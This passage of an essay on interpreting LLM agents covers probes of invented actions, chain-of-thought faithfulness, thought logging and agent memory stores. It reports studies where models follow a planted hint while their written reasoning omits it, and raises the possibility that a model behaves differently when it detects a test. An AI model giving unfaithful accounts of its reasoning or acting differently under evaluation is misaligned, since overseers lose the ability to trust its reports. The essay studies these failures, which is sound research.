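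The probe also depended on the harness. When the researchers presented the same kind of action list in a different format, the probe's predictions became much worse and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction the probe had found reflected both the inventing of actions and the way this harness formatted its lists.

Patching showed that the list mattered. When the researchers scrambled it, the probability of the word "Search" fell to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they scrambled the description of the task. But they couldn't tell what made one list lead to a valid action and another to an invented one. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element. Scrambling the list made no difference in those steps, because the model could find the element in the record of its past actions. A researcher who studied only one of these steps might think the list was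 irrelevant.

They wanted to compare pairs of runs that differed in one detail, as in the experiment with the Space Needle. They tried taking the valid action the model had chosen off the list, but the model then invented an action only 38% of the time. Also, once the two agents had taken different actions, they were on different pages with different histories, so the runs no longer differed in only one detail.

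Aghzal and colleagues blame these difficulties on features of agents that the usual methods don't account for. They seem right about the changing pages and histories, but failing to find a few responsible parts is not evidence that the cause lies outside the model, since the computation may involve many parts. The study covers only one small model and one kind of mistake, but it shows that researchers can predict and often prevent a failure without being able to explain it.

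### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are outside the activations, like the 1 that the cashier writes on her receipt, and they return to the model as input.

Suppose the agent has no calculator and writes "14 × 38.50 = 539", then "539 × 0.85 = 458.15". To find out whether the second line depends on the first, a researcher can change 539 to 529 before the model continues. If it then writes 449.65, it used the written number. If it still writes 458.15, it got there some other way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these as two routes from the prompt, P, to the answer, A:

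P → C → A, and P → A.

A prompt can affect a model's answer through the chain of thought or by bypassing it. When the prompt bypasses it, the chain of thought may look convincing but isn't how the model reached the answer.

Models differ a great deal in which route they use. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing a single step from the written reasoning of general-purpose models changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The study covered 16 models. In o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, and no single step was enough to recover the answer in more than 2% of cases. On the sixth task, medical questions, the answer changed only 24% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or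 reworded it. The effect on the answers also varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links this variation to difficulty, which makes sense because a model has less need to write anything down for an easy sum.

A model's written reasoning can also be an inaccurate account of why it gave its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint to a problem, such as "the answer is 4" in a trigonometry question. The models usually gave the suggested answer and wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also sometimes write a wrong number in one step and then continue as if they had written the correct one.

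These results are consistent with those for o4-mini. A model given the hint "the answer is 4" may write steps that lead to 4, and may need those steps to get there, without mentioning that the hint prompted them. Removing steps shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text is a complete or honest account of what influenced the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions a proposal to treat written reasoning as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to the reader. This fits the cashier, who writes the 1 to help her add, not to explain addition. It also suggests that we should trust written reasoning more when the model can't do the task without it, because the steps are then likely to contain much of the computation. Otherwise, the steps may not contribute to the answer, and models sometimes keep writing long after their answer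 is fixed.

Researchers can use activations to check the text a model writes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses directions in the J-space, the part of a model's activations that a few words can describe, to follow how the content of the activations changes as the model writes. Its central hypothesis is that faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow different paths through the layers and the written steps, so one layer or the final answer alone would not be enough to tell them apart. If this works reliably, it will be a good reason to study the text and the activations together.

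### Beliefs and goals

Written reasoning is attractive partly because it comes in sentences, while most methods for studying a model's internals find only concepts. If features for "discount" and "expired" are both active, the model may represent that the discount has expired or that it hasn't. Even if we knew which, we wouldn't know whether the model was treating it as true or only working out what would follow if it were.

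To fill this gap, Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers' long-term aim should be "thought logging", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. For a program playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, he uses words like "belief" and "goal" in a broad sense in which even a thermostat has a goal.

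He admits that no current method comes close. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers must already know which statements are true, which is easy for positions in a board game but much harder for the rest of the world. It is not obvious how to build a similar probe for goals. Sparse autoencoders find concepts more readily than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but it is often inaccurate and leaves things out.

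In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think this programme relies too much on the inside of the model. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A surgeon may accept that a patient is allergic to penicillin without believing it, and choose another drug because a mistake would be dangerous. Beliefs should change with the evidence, whereas what someone accepts can also change with what is at stake. To find out whether the surgeon believes in the allergy or only accepts it, we have to see what she does when the evidence or the stakes change.

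The same problem arises for the agent, which may use £38.50 as the fare for an estimate but check it again before spending money. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could give the same result whether the agent believes the fare or merely accepts it for now. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from what models do across many situations. They suggest varying a model's training and instructions, the wording of requests, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They base this on an argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, and repeat that group's remark that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

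This objection is strong against attributing a belief on the basis of one probe in one setting. It is much weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers could vary the stakes while running the probe. Friedman and Duede agree that such methods may produce important results. They also raise the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Its behaviour alone could then mislead us, and a difference in its activations might be the only sign of the change.

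Chalmers's thought logger can use facts about the environment as well as the computation, since what a state represents may depend on the outside world. Where those facts are missing, he would describe the state in terms that don't require them, such as "the fare on the page I just opened". He also thinks that what a state represents depends partly on what the system uses it for.

A harder question for Chalmers is where an agent's beliefs are. He says a neural network's active judgements would be in its activations and its standing beliefs in its weights. The agent's information about the discount is in neither the activations nor the weights until the agent opens the file. By the criteria he and Clark proposed for Otto, a file that the agent regularly consults and automatically trusts might hold one of its standing beliefs, in which case a log of the model alone would not include that belief.

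### Does everything come in through the input?

Someone who studies only the model has a good reply to all this. Files, websites and other agents can affect a model only by changing its input. Once the input is fixed, nothing else outside makes any difference to what the model does next:

P(next token | input, weights, everything outside) = P(next token | input, weights).

If the discount matters to the answer, it must appear in the text at some point, and the model's activations can then represent it. A researcher who reads the activations well enough would find it.

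This reply is correct for a single token. It is less helpful for explaining why an agent succeeds or fails, because the cause may be something that never reached the input. For example, in *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a six-turn task about a trip that required five facts, and limited how much of the conversation the model could see at a time. The agents recalled none of the facts when they had no way of keeping them, but recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, depending on the model, when they had a memory store they could write to and search.

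Every fact the agents missed was in the store. They had saved up to 17 items, some duplicates, but searched the store only once per run and got back at most eight. The duplicates crowded out facts the agents needed. When the researchers added a check for duplicates before each save, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

A perfect reading of the model's activations as it answered would have shown that the fact was absent. It could not have shown whether the agent had never saved the fact or had saved it and failed to retrieve it, because the model's input would be the same in both cases. These two faults need different repairs, and the repair that worked here was a change to the harness. Activations from earlier steps might explain why the model saved the same thing twice, but someone would have to look in the store to know to examine them.

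Khan and Lipizzi also claim that a store can count as part of an agent's working memory if it is fast enough and the agent consults it at every step. In reply to Adams and Aizawa, they concede that speed can't prove that a store is part of a thinking process. They claim only that if we already call the model's text its working memory because of the job it does, we should also call a fast store that does the same job working memory. They don't make this claim about the store in the trip task, because the agents searched it so rarely.

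The reply from input also takes the input as given. An agent's input has a history, as did the numbers that reached Hutchins's plotter over the intercom. The input depends on what the agent did earlier, what its tools returned and what the harness kept. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that current methods don't show how an agent's memory changes over time or how an error spreads from one agent to the next.

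When several agents interact, what one model writes becomes part of another's input. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) proposes using the traces that agents leave in a shared environment as a separate source of explanation, alongside each model's internal states. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to examine the messages that many agents had sent one another.

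Messages between agents may be as inaccurate as written reasoning, but this matters less when we want to know what the messages caused. If one agent reports the £38.50 fare as £35.80, the agent that adds up the bill will get £426.02, whatever the first agent's activations contained.
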